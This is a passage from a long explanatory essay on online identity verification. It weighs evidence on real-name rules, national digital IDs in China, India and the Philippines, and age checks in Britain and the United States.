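In *Authentic Identity Representation*, Facebook's parent company, Meta, still requires each person to use one account under the name they go by in everyday life, and promises to seek further information before restricting an account over its name. Meta made its main concession in November 2025, when it began to let members of Facebook Groups post under a nickname if the group's administrators allow it, according to Engadget's *Meta is bringing usernames to Facebook Groups*. Gulf News' *With nickname posting, users are given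 a forum-style identity option* reports that administrators and Meta can still see the profile behind the nickname. A mosque's discussion group could use nicknames to hide its members' names from an undercover officer who joined as an ordinary member, but not from one who became an administrator, or from an agency that obtained Meta's records.

### Do people behave better under their own names?

Facebook's main evidence was a review of reports from 2015. Schultz wrote that people using names other than their own were eight times more likely than other users to bully, harass or otherwise abuse people. But the comparison covered only false names that someone had reported and Facebook had checked. People often report an account because it has annoyed them, so reported accounts would probably include more abusers than average whatever names they used. The figure is also not evidence that those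 people would have behaved better under their real names.

Studies of newspaper comments avoid this problem but have others. Arthur Santana's *Virtuous or Vitriolic* (2014) compared 11 American newspapers and classed 53% of comments as uncivil on sites that allowed anonymity, against 29% on sites that did not, but the papers also had different readers and moderators. Knustad and Johansson's *Anonymity and Inhibition in Newspaper Comments* (2021) compared named and anonymous commenters within *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Anonymous comments were only very slightly more toxic, and toxicity differed much more between the two papers. Moderation could explain that difference, since the *Times* used different filtering software and highlighted good comments.

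The Huffington Post changed its commenting rules twice, which allowed researchers to compare different rules at a single publication. Alfred Moore and colleagues, in *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (2021), analysed about 45 million comments from 2013 to 2015. At first, users could open unlimited accounts under invented names. From December 2013 they had to authenticate through Facebook, but could still comment under a lasting pseudonym. In mid-2014 the site moved its comments to Facebook's own system, which showed the names on users' profiles.

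Moore and colleagues scored comments for "cognitive complexity", based on words that suggest the writer is giving reasons or drawing distinctions. The score rose when pseudonyms became durable and fell when real names replaced them, though not back to its original level. This suggests that a reputation to protect matters more than a legal name. However, the study had no control group, and the move to Facebook also changed the layout, the moderation and probably the people who chose to comment. A complex comment can also be abusive. The durable pseudonyms depended on a Facebook login, which hid users from each other but not necessarily from the companies involved, so the study is better evidence for keeping an identity on file than for anonymity.

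For *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (2016), Katja Rost, Lea Stahel and Bruno Frey examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website, where signers could choose whether the public saw their names. Commenters who showed their names used more aggressive language than those who hid them. The researchers' explanation is that people who attack a politician or company for breaking a shared norm expect their own side to approve, and want the credit.

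This is a serious objection to the idea that shame keeps named people polite, but it applies best to anger at the powerful. Someone who sends racist messages to a stranger may not want to be known for it. The signers also chose whether to be named, and bolder people may be both more aggressive and less inclined to hide their names. The study therefore doesn't show that compulsory names would make anyone more aggressive. Together with the modest fall in swearing after South Korea's law, these results suggest that using real names affects behavior in some places, but usually less than moderation and the site's norms do.

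### Racist abuse after the Euro 2020 final

On 11 July 2021 England's men lost the final of the European football championship on penalties. The three players who missed, Marcus Rashford, Jadon Sancho and Bukayo Saka, are Black, and they received racist abuse online. Twitter removed 1,622 posts during the match and in the 24 hours after it. It later reported that 99% of the accounts it suspended "were not anonymous", and concluded that ID checks would probably not have prevented the abuse. The Belfer Center's *Why Online Anonymity Matters*, an essay by the researcher Afsaneh Rigot, who works under a pseudonym, cites this as evidence that anonymity does not fuel abuse.

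The figure can't support that much. Twitter did not require real names, and it matters a great deal whether "not anonymous" meant that an account displayed a plausible name or only that Twitter held an email address or phone number for its owner. Twitter also gave no equivalent figure for accounts that had abused nobody. If 99% of all accounts counted as identifiable, the abusive ones would be just as identifiable as the rest. The figure does suggest that many of the abusers were not carefully hiding their identities, so Twitter failed to stop them partly because it did not act on information it already had.

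A British ID rule would also have done little about accounts held abroad. By early August 2021 the UK Football Policing Unit had judged 207 posts about the players to be criminal. It had traced 34 of the accounts to Britain and 123 to other countries, and was waiting for platforms to supply data on the other 50. An ID check might have identified the holders of those 50 accounts sooner. Twitter, by contrast, said that Britain was by far the largest source of the posts it had removed. The police count covered several platforms and included only posts that the police thought broke the law.

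### Russia's false Black activists

Real names seem to have done little for manners, and they also did not keep impostors off Facebook during the 2016 US election. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran influence campaigns for Russia, posed as American activists on the site while Facebook was enforcing its real-name rule.

The US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019) found that Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. More than 66% of the agency's Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and it aimed many of them at cities with large Black communities. One of its most successful pages, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million engagements, such as likes, shares and comments. That figure doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, but it shows that a foreign impostor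 could gather a large audience by claiming to speak for a community the US government had long watched.

Facebook's enforcement was badly suited to catching this. Staff mainly checked names after someone complained, and an invented but ordinary American name was less likely to attract attention than "Lone Hill" or "Sister Roma". Pages offered another way round the rule because they did not have to reveal who ran them. Schultz's letter recommended them to political activists for that reason, as a substitute for pseudonyms, but the same anonymity concealed the people impersonating dissidents through the "Blacktivist" page.

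In one case, local knowledge worked better. Heber Brown III, a Baptist pastor in Baltimore, told CNN in 2017 that he had messaged the "Blacktivist" page to object when it promoted a rally in his city without involving local organisers. Brown didn't know that the page was Russian, but he could tell that outsiders ran it.

Checking documents would have made the operation harder, though perhaps not impossible. A US indictment of February 2018 accused agency staff of using stolen American identities and false driving licences to open payment accounts. That year Facebook began requiring people who managed pages with large American audiences to confirm their identity and location. This probably makes it harder to create a new "Blacktivist", but it also means that an activist who runs a popular page can no longer stay anonymous to Facebook. The rule would also not expose an officer like the one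 behind Memphis's "Bob Smith" account if the officer used a page too small for it to apply.

### The case for verification, and making it optional

Some of the strongest calls for ID checks in Britain have come from people who suffer racist abuse or whose families do. Katie Price, a television personality whose son Harvey is disabled and mixed-race, started a petition in 2021 to require verified ID for every new social media account. Nearly 700,000 people signed it. That September, Rio Ferdinand, a Black former England captain, told a parliamentary committee that online anonymity was a problem for everybody in society.

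They argue that if a platform knows who an abuser is, the police can find that person, and a ban can last because the abuser can't return an hour later with a new account. This doesn't depend on people becoming nicer under their real names. None of the comment studies tests this argument, and Twitter's 99% figure doesn't refute it, since an identifiable account can still be easy to replace. Abuse also silences people, because a Black footballer who leaves a platform over racist messages loses the use of it as much as a dissident who leaves over an ID check.

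But a compulsory check would also cover people who use pseudonyms to escape the same kind of abuse. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 instead requires the largest platforms, which it calls Category 1 services, to offer every adult optional verification and a filter. The filter stops unverified users from interacting with a person's posts and makes that person less likely to see posts by unverified users. A footballer could therefore switch off replies from unverified strangers without a law that makes those strangers prove their identity.

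*Summary of each section* (2026) sets out how Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, would apply these duties. Ofcom says that the ability to create anonymous or fake profiles is a risk factor for a range of illegal harms, and that verification and filtering "could go some way" to reducing the risks. It proposes that checks be relevant to their stated purpose, reliable, inclusive and clear, but would leave most of the design to platforms. It consulted on the proposals from 10 July to 2 October 2026.

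Two weeks into the consultation, Meta announced a free badge for Facebook users. Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026) explains that a user records a short video selfie, which Meta compares with the photographs on the profile. The badge is optional, open to adults in good standing, and unavailable to pages. It is meant to show that a real person is behind a profile, but it does not establish that person's name. Someone could pass with an invented name and photographs of their own face.

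This is partly an advantage for people with reason to fear an identity record, because they can get the badge without sending a document. Supporters of verification consider the check too weak. *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge* (Babbs and Stewardson, 2026), written for Clean Up the Internet, which campaigns for stronger verification, points out that Meta checks the selfie against no independent source and has stated no limit on how many accounts one face can verify. Without such a limit, an abuser could return after a ban with another badge. The paper also notes that Meta has not explained how it will handle the data.

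Babbs and Stewardson argue that Ofcom's draft is loose enough that the badge might satisfy much of it. If so, a footballer's filter could let through badged accounts that nobody can trace and block a supporter who doesn't want to give Meta a video of their face.

A stronger check would make the filter more useful to targets of abuse, but it would also put unverified users at a greater disadvantage. A pseudonymous activist loses little if only a few people switch the filter on. If most people do, or if platforms turn it on by default, the activist can still post but will reach few people outside their existing circle. Ofcom proposes that the filter should not materially interfere with a platform's core offering, which may limit this loss of reach. The effect will depend on choices Ofcom would leave to the platforms, such as whether the filter covers search results and public comments as well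 as direct replies.

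## National digital identity in China, India and the Philippines

China, India and the Philippines each have a state identity system that websites could use instead of collecting passports themselves, whereas Britain leaves platforms to design their own identity checks.

A national digital identity system can harm people through secondary use of their records. It can also exclude them from something they are entitled to if they can't pass the identity check, perhaps because they have no valid document or a scanner can't read their fingerprints. The best evidence of exclusion comes from India and the clearest evidence of secondary use from China, though most of the Chinese evidence predates the country's current digital ID. The Philippine plan to link national IDs to Facebook was still a proposal in autumn 2026, so the evidence there comes mainly from an earlier law on phone registration.

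### China's network number

Chinese authorities have tied online accounts to legal names for well over a decade. Beijing's city government ordered microblog companies to verify their users in December 2011. The national legislature extended the duty to the whole country a year later, four months after South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a similar law. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires posting and messaging services to refuse anyone who does not prove their identity. Most people do this with a phone number, because phone companies must check a customer's ID card before supplying a new SIM card. Since December 2019, the companies must also check the customer's face. Users can normally post under a nickname, but in October 2023 the largest platforms announced that they would show the legal names of popular commentators on subjects such as politics and finance.

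These rules left copies of the same personal details with a great many companies, and the government presents its new digital ID as a remedy. The Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police, released a pilot app in June 2023. Officials said they received more than 17,000 comments on the draft rules, according to China Media Project. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2025. The system works as follows:

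1. The user scans an identity document with the government's app, then submits a facial scan, a phone number and a password, as Nationality for All's *China* describes.
2. The user receives a network number, which is a code that stands for them but does not contain their name or ID number. They also receive a network certificate, a digital credential that proves the number is theirs.
3. To open an account on a participating platform, the user chooses the network ID and confirms the request in the app. The government's service tells the platform whether the user has passed.
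4. The platform marks the account as verified. It should not then ask for a name or ID number as well, unless the user agrees or another law requires it.

China's digital ID improves privacy because a platform can't leak or sell a name it never received. NCHRD's *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports that platforms are not allowed to store the real identity of anyone who uses the ID. The government's service may collect only what is strictly necessary for authentication, according to Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*.

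But the ministry knows whose number it is, and the government's service has to answer each platform's request, so officials could list every account someone has opened with the ID, from a news forum to a dating app. The rules limit what the service may collect, but no independent body seems able to check that the police comply.

The police could already order any Chinese platform to identify a user, so the change is easy to exaggerate. However, they now have less need to ask platforms for this information. The authorities could also cancel a certificate. A critic quoted by NCHRD says this could erase someone's "entire online existence", whereas a person banned from one platform can still use others. Cancellation would have that effect only if platforms stopped accepting any other proof of identity, and for now people can still verify themselves in other ways.

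### Is the Chinese ID voluntary, and has it affected speech?

ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression group, described the draft rules as requiring internet users to register through the app. The final rules make enrolment voluntary, but real-name registration is still compulsory. The lawyers Gong and Qu, in *A Deep Dive into China’s Network ID Proposal*, describe the network number as a means of real-name registration. Users who don't enrol must therefore have someone else check their identity.

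Few people had chosen the government's app when the final rules came out. Officials said in May 2025 that about six million people had activated the ID and used it 12.5 million times. Those people made up less than 1% of China's 1.1 billion internet users and averaged about two checks each, so the state can't have learned much from the ID by then.

Critics expect people to face growing pressure to enrol. In a July 2024 post on the microblog service Weibo, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the plan to the health codes that had restricted people's movements during the pandemic. Weibo removed the post and suspended her account.

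Nobody seems to have measured the network number's effect on speech. The closest evidence comes from March 2012, when Weibo was due to start enforcing Beijing's real-name rule. Fu, Chan and Chau (2013), in *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, studied users with more than 1,000 followers and concluded that the rule might have stopped some of them from writing about social and political subjects. Their caution was justified because the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of other events. A prominent politician, Bo Xilai, had just fallen from power, and Weibo suspended all comments for three days soon afterwards as the authorities tried to contain rumours of a coup. Weibo's owner also admitted to investors that it had not managed to verify all its users.

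Religious groups in China face a stricter version of the real-name rule. Since March 2022 only organisations with a government licence may preach online, and they must register the real names of people who take part. In 2023 the Christian group ChinaAid reported that worshippers in Henan province had to enter their name, ID number and occupation in an app before reserving a place at a service. Police in the American South compiled similar lists by writing down licence plates outside churches.

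The strongest evidence of secondary use comes from Xinjiang, where the state has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) analyses an app that connected police there to a regional surveillance system. The system flagged people as suspicious for reasons that included using a phone registered to someone else. Officials had promoted phone registration as a way to fight fraud and other crime, but police used it to choose people to investigate, even though relatives often share phones.

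The app does not show how many people the police detained for this reason, and it predates the network number. But it is direct evidence of how the police used an identity register in a place where the state treated a whole ethnic group as suspect.

### Aadhaar and the ration shops of Jharkhand

India's national ID, Aadhaar, is a 12-digit number that the government has issued to more than a billion residents since 2010. Officials record each person's fingerprints, irises and photograph at enrolment. To check someone's identity, a shop or office sends the number and a new scan to a central database, where software compares the scan with the original and returns a yes or no. The check can fail if manual work has worn down the person's fingerprints, the internet connection drops, or a clerk has linked the number to the wrong record.

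The best study of what such checks achieve is *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025). Indian states provide subsidised grain through ration shops, and some shopkeepers illegally sell part of it on the open market. In 2016 Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states, began to require fingerprint checks in these shops. It agreed to introduce them in a random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries, so the researchers could compare similar places with and without the checks.

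The 2020 version of their study reports that the checks alone did not measurably reduce the amount of grain that went missing. A shopkeeper can scan a genuine customer's finger and still hand over too little. Collecting food became slightly more costly for the average customer. The value of the food received fell by 10% for the about 23% of beneficiaries who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand.

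In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should have left, and reduced new deliveries accordingly. Much less grain then went missing, but customers also received less, because shopkeepers passed on part of the cut. The state abandoned the policy within months. This stage was not randomised, so the evidence for its effects is weaker than for those of the fingerprint checks.

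Over the course of the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate.

Jharkhand also cancelled many ration cards between 2016 and 2018, saying they belonged to "ghost" beneficiaries. According to The Wire, the same researchers found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died after officials cancelled her family's card. Activists said she had starved, while the government blamed malaria.

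Economists still disagree about how to judge the reforms overall. In an exchange in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Jean Drèze and colleagues called the reforms pain without gain and argued that one short-lived policy did not change this assessment. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their own interpretation. The two groups differ largely on how much weight to give the savings of late 2017.

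Biometric checks don't always exclude people. In an earlier randomised trial in Andhra Pradesh, the same researchers found that biometric smartcards made wage and pension payments faster and reduced theft, without reducing access to the programmes. Officials could still pay someone whose fingerprint scan had failed. Muralidharan and colleagues later drew five suggestions from their work in both states, and put safeguards first.

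These trials concern food and wages, so their figures can't predict how many people would lose a social media account. But people with worn fingerprints or a mismatched record would face the same obstacle online, and staff at a platform with hundreds of millions of users are less likely than a local official to know them and make an exception.

### India's limits on Aadhaar, and their loosening

India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar law in September 2018, by four votes to one. The government could still require an Aadhaar number for welfare benefits and income tax. But the Court stopped private companies from using the law to demand Aadhaar checks, and struck down rules that tied the number to bank accounts and mobile phones. It also cut the time that the authority in charge of Aadhaar could keep records of checks from five years to six months. Years of such records could reveal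 where a person had worked, banked or sought help.

Parliament and the government have since relaxed the limits on companies. A 2019 law allowed banks and phone companies to offer Aadhaar checks to customers who choose them. In January 2025 the government opened the system to businesses in other fields, such as travel and online shopping, if officials approve the purpose. A 2021 law lets election officials ask voters for their Aadhaar number. All these uses are legally voluntary, though a customer at a bank counter may not know they can refuse. India has not required Aadhaar for social media, but its 2021 internet rules require large platforms to offer voluntary verification, much as Britain's law does.

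Indian police also tried to use the database to investigate a rape in Goa, where a court ordered the Aadhaar authority to hand over the biometrics of everyone enrolled in the state. The authority appealed, and the Supreme Court blocked the transfer in March 2014. Parliament later banned sharing fingerprints and iris scans for any such purpose. India therefore has a better record than China on secondary use, partly because the authority was willing to challenge the order and the courts could block it.

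### The Philippine plan for Facebook

In January 2026 the Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) published a draft order that would have made platforms link every account to a legal identity, using registered SIM cards. Its aims included identifying scammers and removing automated accounts that manipulate public opinion, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT seeks input on mandatory social media ID verification* (2026). Users could have kept a pseudonym in public and held several accounts. Authorities could have obtained their details with a subpoena or court order, according to The Manila Times' *Groups oppose proposed DICT social media policy* (2026).

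DICT undersecretary Sarah Sison acknowledged concerns about free speech but said the government had to balance them against security and child protection (Watchmen Daily Journal, *No more alter accounts?*, 2026). Days later, DICT secretary Henry Aguda dropped the compulsory plan. *Philippines drops mandatory social media verification after rights, cost concerns* (Galvez, 2026) reports that the limits of what platforms could do also influenced the decision.

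Identity checks returned in September as a child-safety measure. *Tech professionals warn of privacy risks in proposed ID rule* (Sanz, 2026) reports that the government had blamed social media and online games for a series of school shootings, and that the DICT called the national ID the "safest" way to verify ages. Aguda told legislators that Meta would send a team to study how its platforms could accept the ID.

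*Meta to study PH national ID integration with its platforms* (Sampang, 2026) describes the model Aguda had in mind, in which the game platform Roblox would use a government service to confirm a player's age without receiving personal information. Meta was concerned that if it did this for one country, it would have to do it for about 170.

As in China, the platform would learn little, but the state would handle each check. The 2018 law that created the Philippine ID requires the registry to keep details of authentication requests, including who made them and when. An entry for Facebook could help an investigator find a person's account if Facebook kept a record of the same check, though the entry alone would not show which account the person had opened.

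Legislation could make such checks compulsory. In September Senator Panfilo Lacson proposed making the national ID the main proof of age for opening a social media account, because he thought letting platforms choose between methods would create loopholes, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Lacson wants National ID required for social media access* (2026). In October the Senate voted to bar everyone under 18 from social media and other high-risk services, while the House preferred a minimum age of 13, with parental consent up to 17. In early November the two chambers had yet to agree on a single text, according to Interaksyon's *Lawmakers urged to balance child online safety with digital rights* (2026). To enforce either limit reliably, a platform would have to check adults too.

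On 24 November the DICT, by then under a new secretary, signed an agreement with Meta to cooperate against scams, deepfakes and child exploitation, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, Meta sign online safety deal after months of talks* (2026).

### What SIM registration achieved

The Philippines has already tried to reduce online crime through a law, signed in October 2022, that required everyone to register their SIM cards under their own name. By the final deadline in July 2023, users had registered about 114 million of the country's 168 million SIMs, though many of the rest were probably spares or no longer in use. In September 2023, an official of the National Bureau of Investigation told the Senate that his team had registered a SIM using a picture of a monkey.

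Ian Aragoza, who chairs the Computer Professionals' Union, said scammers got round the law by acquiring SIMs registered to other people (Geronimo, 2026, *DICT bid to require National ID to social media*). The union says the law did not solve cybercrime. The Foundation for Media Alternatives' *Joint Statement Calling for the Immediate Scrapping of DICT's Department Circular* calls the law's effectiveness "suspect, at best".

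These are the views of the law's opponents. A rise in reported scams would not prove them right, because scams might have risen even faster without the law. But the January draft relied on the same SIM register, so a fraudster with someone else's SIM could also have verified a Facebook account. A check against the national ID database would be harder to fool.

### Activists and church workers

The Philippine state has fought a communist insurgency since 1969, and officials have often accused lawful activists of belonging to it, a practice known as red-tagging. In 2019 the military included the National Council of Churches in the Philippines in a list of alleged communist fronts. A year earlier, the justice department had asked a court to declare more than 600 people terrorists, including Zara Alvarez, a human rights worker. The department later cut its list to two names. A gunman killed Alvarez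 in 2020, though nobody has proved that the list led to her death. In a decision published in 2024, the Philippine Supreme Court recognised red-tagging as a threat to life, liberty and security.

Officials compiled these lists without a register of social media accounts, and many of the people on them were already well known. Verification would mainly increase the risk to people who support such groups under pseudonyms. The Foundation for Media Alternatives argued that the January draft's promise of pseudonyms would not protect them, because the authorities could still trace their identities. It also warned that officials could use the draft's vague language about "destabilization of national security" against critics.

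*Proposed socmed registration repressive* (Nacional, 2026) reports another objection, that the draft set no clear, strict limits on reusing verification data or comparing it with other records. Officials would largely decide for themselves how else to use the data. Evidence so far shows that Philippine officials have blacklisted activists, but not that they used ID or SIM records to do it.

### Remedies for exclusion and secondary use

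Secondary use of biometrics can exclude people. In 2019 Indian officials collected biometrics from about 2.7 million people in the state of Assam who were trying to prove their citizenship, many of them Bengali-speaking Muslims and Hindus. The government then locked the biometrics, which prevented these people from getting Aadhaar numbers and the services that required one. In August 2024 the government announced that it would unlock the biometrics of about 935,000 of them.

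*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) argues that governments should phase out lifelong identity numbers such as India's Aadhaar. If a clinic and an employer both store the same number, anyone who obtains both databases can match their records, and AI makes it easy to extract such numbers from scanned forms and leaked files. Palakodety proposes that people generate many identifiers and give a different one to each organisation. A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that a statement is true, would show that an identifier is valid without exposing the others. India took a small step in this direction in 2018, when it began giving some organisations their own substitute codes for Aadhaar numbers.

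Palakodety's scheme is a theoretical sketch that nobody has tried on a national population. It would make using the records for other purposes harder, but a labourer whose fingerprints won't scan might still go without food. Letting an official override a failed scan, as in Andhra Pradesh, would help the labourer but wouldn't stop the police from searching the records.

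## Age checks in Britain and the United States

A site that has to keep children out needs to know much less about its users than a national ID system does, but it has to check adults too. Laws meant to protect children have therefore made age checks probably the most common way for people in Britain and the United States to verify themselves before reading or posting online. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

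### What each check leaves behind

Sites can check ages in several ways, which leave different records with different companies.

| Method | What the user provides | What the site needs to learn | Who may hold a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID matching | A document and a live picture of the user's face | Pass or fail | The company that runs the check, which may be the site itself |
| Face estimation | A selfie or short video, from which software guesses an age | Pass or fail | The same, or nobody if the software runs only on the user's device |
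| Bank or credit card check | Permission to consult the bank's record, or card details | Pass or fail | The bank and the checking company |
| Email or phone check | An email address or phone number | Pass or fail | The checking company, and the phone network if it confirms the age |
| Digital identity service | Proof of identity, given once and reused | Pass or fail | The identity service |
| App store check | Proof of age, given once to the store | An age range | Apple or Google, which also know what the user downloads |

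Many companies told Ofcom that they kept little or no personal data. One pornographic site said its contractor held faces and documents for up to an hour. A social media company said it generally stored data for 72 hours and never for more than 30 days. Two others said their software ran entirely on the user's device, so no picture reached a server. These are the companies' own accounts, though they were answering a legal demand from their regulator.

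Four of the nine social media services in the sample started by guessing ages from what people did on the platform. This method requires no document from most users, but the company has to analyse their behaviour.

In US states that require age checks, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that carry them out, according to research cited by Porcelli. It often collects a photo of the user's face, a government ID and the name of the site the person wants to visit, and this information may reach other companies. A hacker or an official who wanted to know which adult sites somebody used might therefore need data from only one company.

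### Britain's rules for adults and under-16s

Britain's Online Safety Act requires pornographic sites to use "highly effective" age checks. The duty began in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography. Since July 2025 it has also covered sites that allow users to post pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Platforms can limit checks to users who try to open restricted material, but they have sometimes restricted too much. In August 2025 BBC Verify found that X and Reddit had put some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine behind age checks.

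On 8 December 2026 the government laid much broader regulations before Parliament that would stop under-16s from holding social media accounts from 26 May 2027. Both Houses must still approve them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026). In *Childhood first* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport expects the rules to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. Messaging apps are exempt, so a mosque's WhatsApp group would be unaffected, but people wanting to join its Facebook group might have to prove their age.

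*UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four methods that Ofcom considers reliable for proving that someone is 16: photo ID, bank records, digital identity services and facial age estimation. Facial age estimation can be wrong by a few years, so Ofcom suggests backing it up with a second method. About 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have a photo ID, and the rest might need to get one.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says that many adults won't need a check, while Ofcom says that many will. Both can be right. The fact sheet exempts adults whose account is more than 16 years old, has a credit card attached or uses an email address that is age-verified in other ways. These exemptions favour people whose accounts are old or already tied to other records. Someone who opened a pseudonymous account last year, with a new email address and no card,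 would not qualify. People who have taken the most care not to be identified are therefore among the most likely to face a check.

### State laws and the KIDS Act

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) reports that since 2023, 25 US states have brought in age-check laws that led Pornhub and other prominent adult sites to restrict access for everyone in those states. Some states have also passed laws that require age checks for social media or app stores.

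Congress has not agreed on a national rule. The House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117 at the end of June 2026 (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). Unlike the House bill, the Senate's rival Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give platforms a legal duty to prevent certain harms to minors. A Senate committee approved KOSA unanimously in August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026), but Senator Rand Paul then blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent. As of 9 October, neither bill had become law and the two chambers were still divided (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026). Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

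Neither bill bans under-16s, and the House bill states that its main section on child safety does not require age verification. Techdirt's *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026), written by a critic before the vote, argues that this assurance means little. Platforms would owe special protections to any user they knew "or should have known" was under 17, so a cautious company would check everyone to avoid being sued. This prediction is reasonable, especially for small companies that can't afford a lawsuit, but large platforms might guess ages from behaviour instead of asking for documents.

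### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

The US Supreme Court made age-check laws much easier to defend on 27 June 2025. Texas had required age checks on sites where more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors could prove they were adults with a government ID or with records such as mortgage or employment documents, and the law prohibited whoever ran the check from keeping identifying information. The Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, argued that the law burdened adults who had a right to see the material.

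The case was mostly about how strictly the Court should review the law. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to do so. Under intermediate scrutiny, it only has to show that the law advances an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The trial judge had applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The appeals court had asked only whether the law was rational, which is the easiest test to pass.

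Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a six-justice majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that states may keep children from material that is obscene for them, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults was therefore incidental. Texas did not have to prove that a less restrictive method, such as filtering software on children's devices, would not work as well.

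Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Court had applied strict scrutiny in four similar cases. She thought Texas's law might survive it, but wanted the state to show that it could not protect children while burdening adults less. She also rejected the comparison with showing ID in a shop, because a website visitor hands over information about their identity and viewing habits without knowing where it will end up.

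Thomas answered the privacy objection partly by saying that the stigma of watching pornography had never exempted the industry from valid regulation. But in *NAACP v. Alabama*, the hostility that members faced was a reason to protect their names. The two decisions are compatible, since Texas was not asking for a list of names and children have no right to see the material it restricted. Children do have a right to read most of what is on social media, however, so the reasoning in *Paxton* does not obviously apply to age checks there.

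Lower courts disagreed about this in the first six months. Most of the cases came from NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies:

- Mississippi requires social media companies to make reasonable efforts to verify every user's age, and to get a parent's consent for minors. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the state enforce the law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. Bluesky, a small social network, responded by cutting off users in the state.
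- In November 2025 a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14. By two votes to one, the judges applied intermediate scrutiny and thought the law would probably survive.
- In December 2025 a federal judge blocked Louisiana's social media law.
- The same month another judge temporarily blocked a Texas law requiring app stores to check everyone's age. He applied strict scrutiny and compared the law to making bookshops check every customer at the door.

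### Who the checks stop, and where the others go

Britain's ten most popular pornographic sites all now check users' ages. According to Ofcom, 64 of the top 100 did so in June 2026, and another ten blocked British users. About 90% of the busier sites had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of those with little traffic. Ofcom has fined seven companies, one of them £1.35 million.

Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. Some people probably watched less, but others went elsewhere. Ofcom followed 17 sites without checks, and ten of them gained visitors, including one that grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. The figures also exclude anyone who had already switched on a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country. *Online Safety*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, notes that VPN use rose in the six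 months after the checks began.

The American evidence suggests more evasion. Brown and colleagues tracked individual people's browsing and estimated what became of every 100 hours that users had spent on the top adult sites before the state laws:

- About 50 hours were on sites that ignored the laws and never restricted access.
- About 30 continued through VPNs.
- About ten moved from sites that complied to sites that did not.
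- Only about ten disappeared.

These figures cover all browsing, so they don't show how much less children watched. They also reflect large sites blocking everyone, not only sites checking ages. *Age verification and public adaptation* found a similar pattern in searches. In the three months after the state laws took effect, searches for a major site without checks rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Searches show interest more than use, so the browsing study is the better guide to how many people got round the laws.

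Ofcom also tracked the devices of British children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8% of them opened a pornographic site, but half of those children opened only sites with checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds. That suggests the checks turn many children away. However, 4% of the children tracked reached sites that probably showed them pornography. In a separate survey, 5% of those aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach something meant for older people, and others may not have admitted it.

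The checks have achieved much less elsewhere. In late 2025, 73% of children aged 11 to 17 remembered seeing harmful content online in the previous four weeks, about the same as the 70% who did before the duties began. The law doesn't require checks on platforms that ban the worst material, so this is partly a failure of moderation. About 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds used one of the three biggest dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, though both samples were small. Ofcom also suspects that some platforms guessing ages from behaviour missed a large share of their child users. In June 2026, an Ofcom official told the government that the evidence did not yet show that this method could enforce an under-16 ban effectively while preserving privacy (Griffiths, 2026, *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*).

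Ofcom measured site traffic and what children saw, but not whether adults stopped taking part in political or religious discussions. The fall in visits to pornographic sites suggests that many adults would rather leave than verify their age. It is no basis for predicting how many would leave a political forum, because people may guard their sexual habits more closely than their opinions, although someone whose mosque has been under police surveillance might guard both.

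### The case for checks, and the answer on privacy

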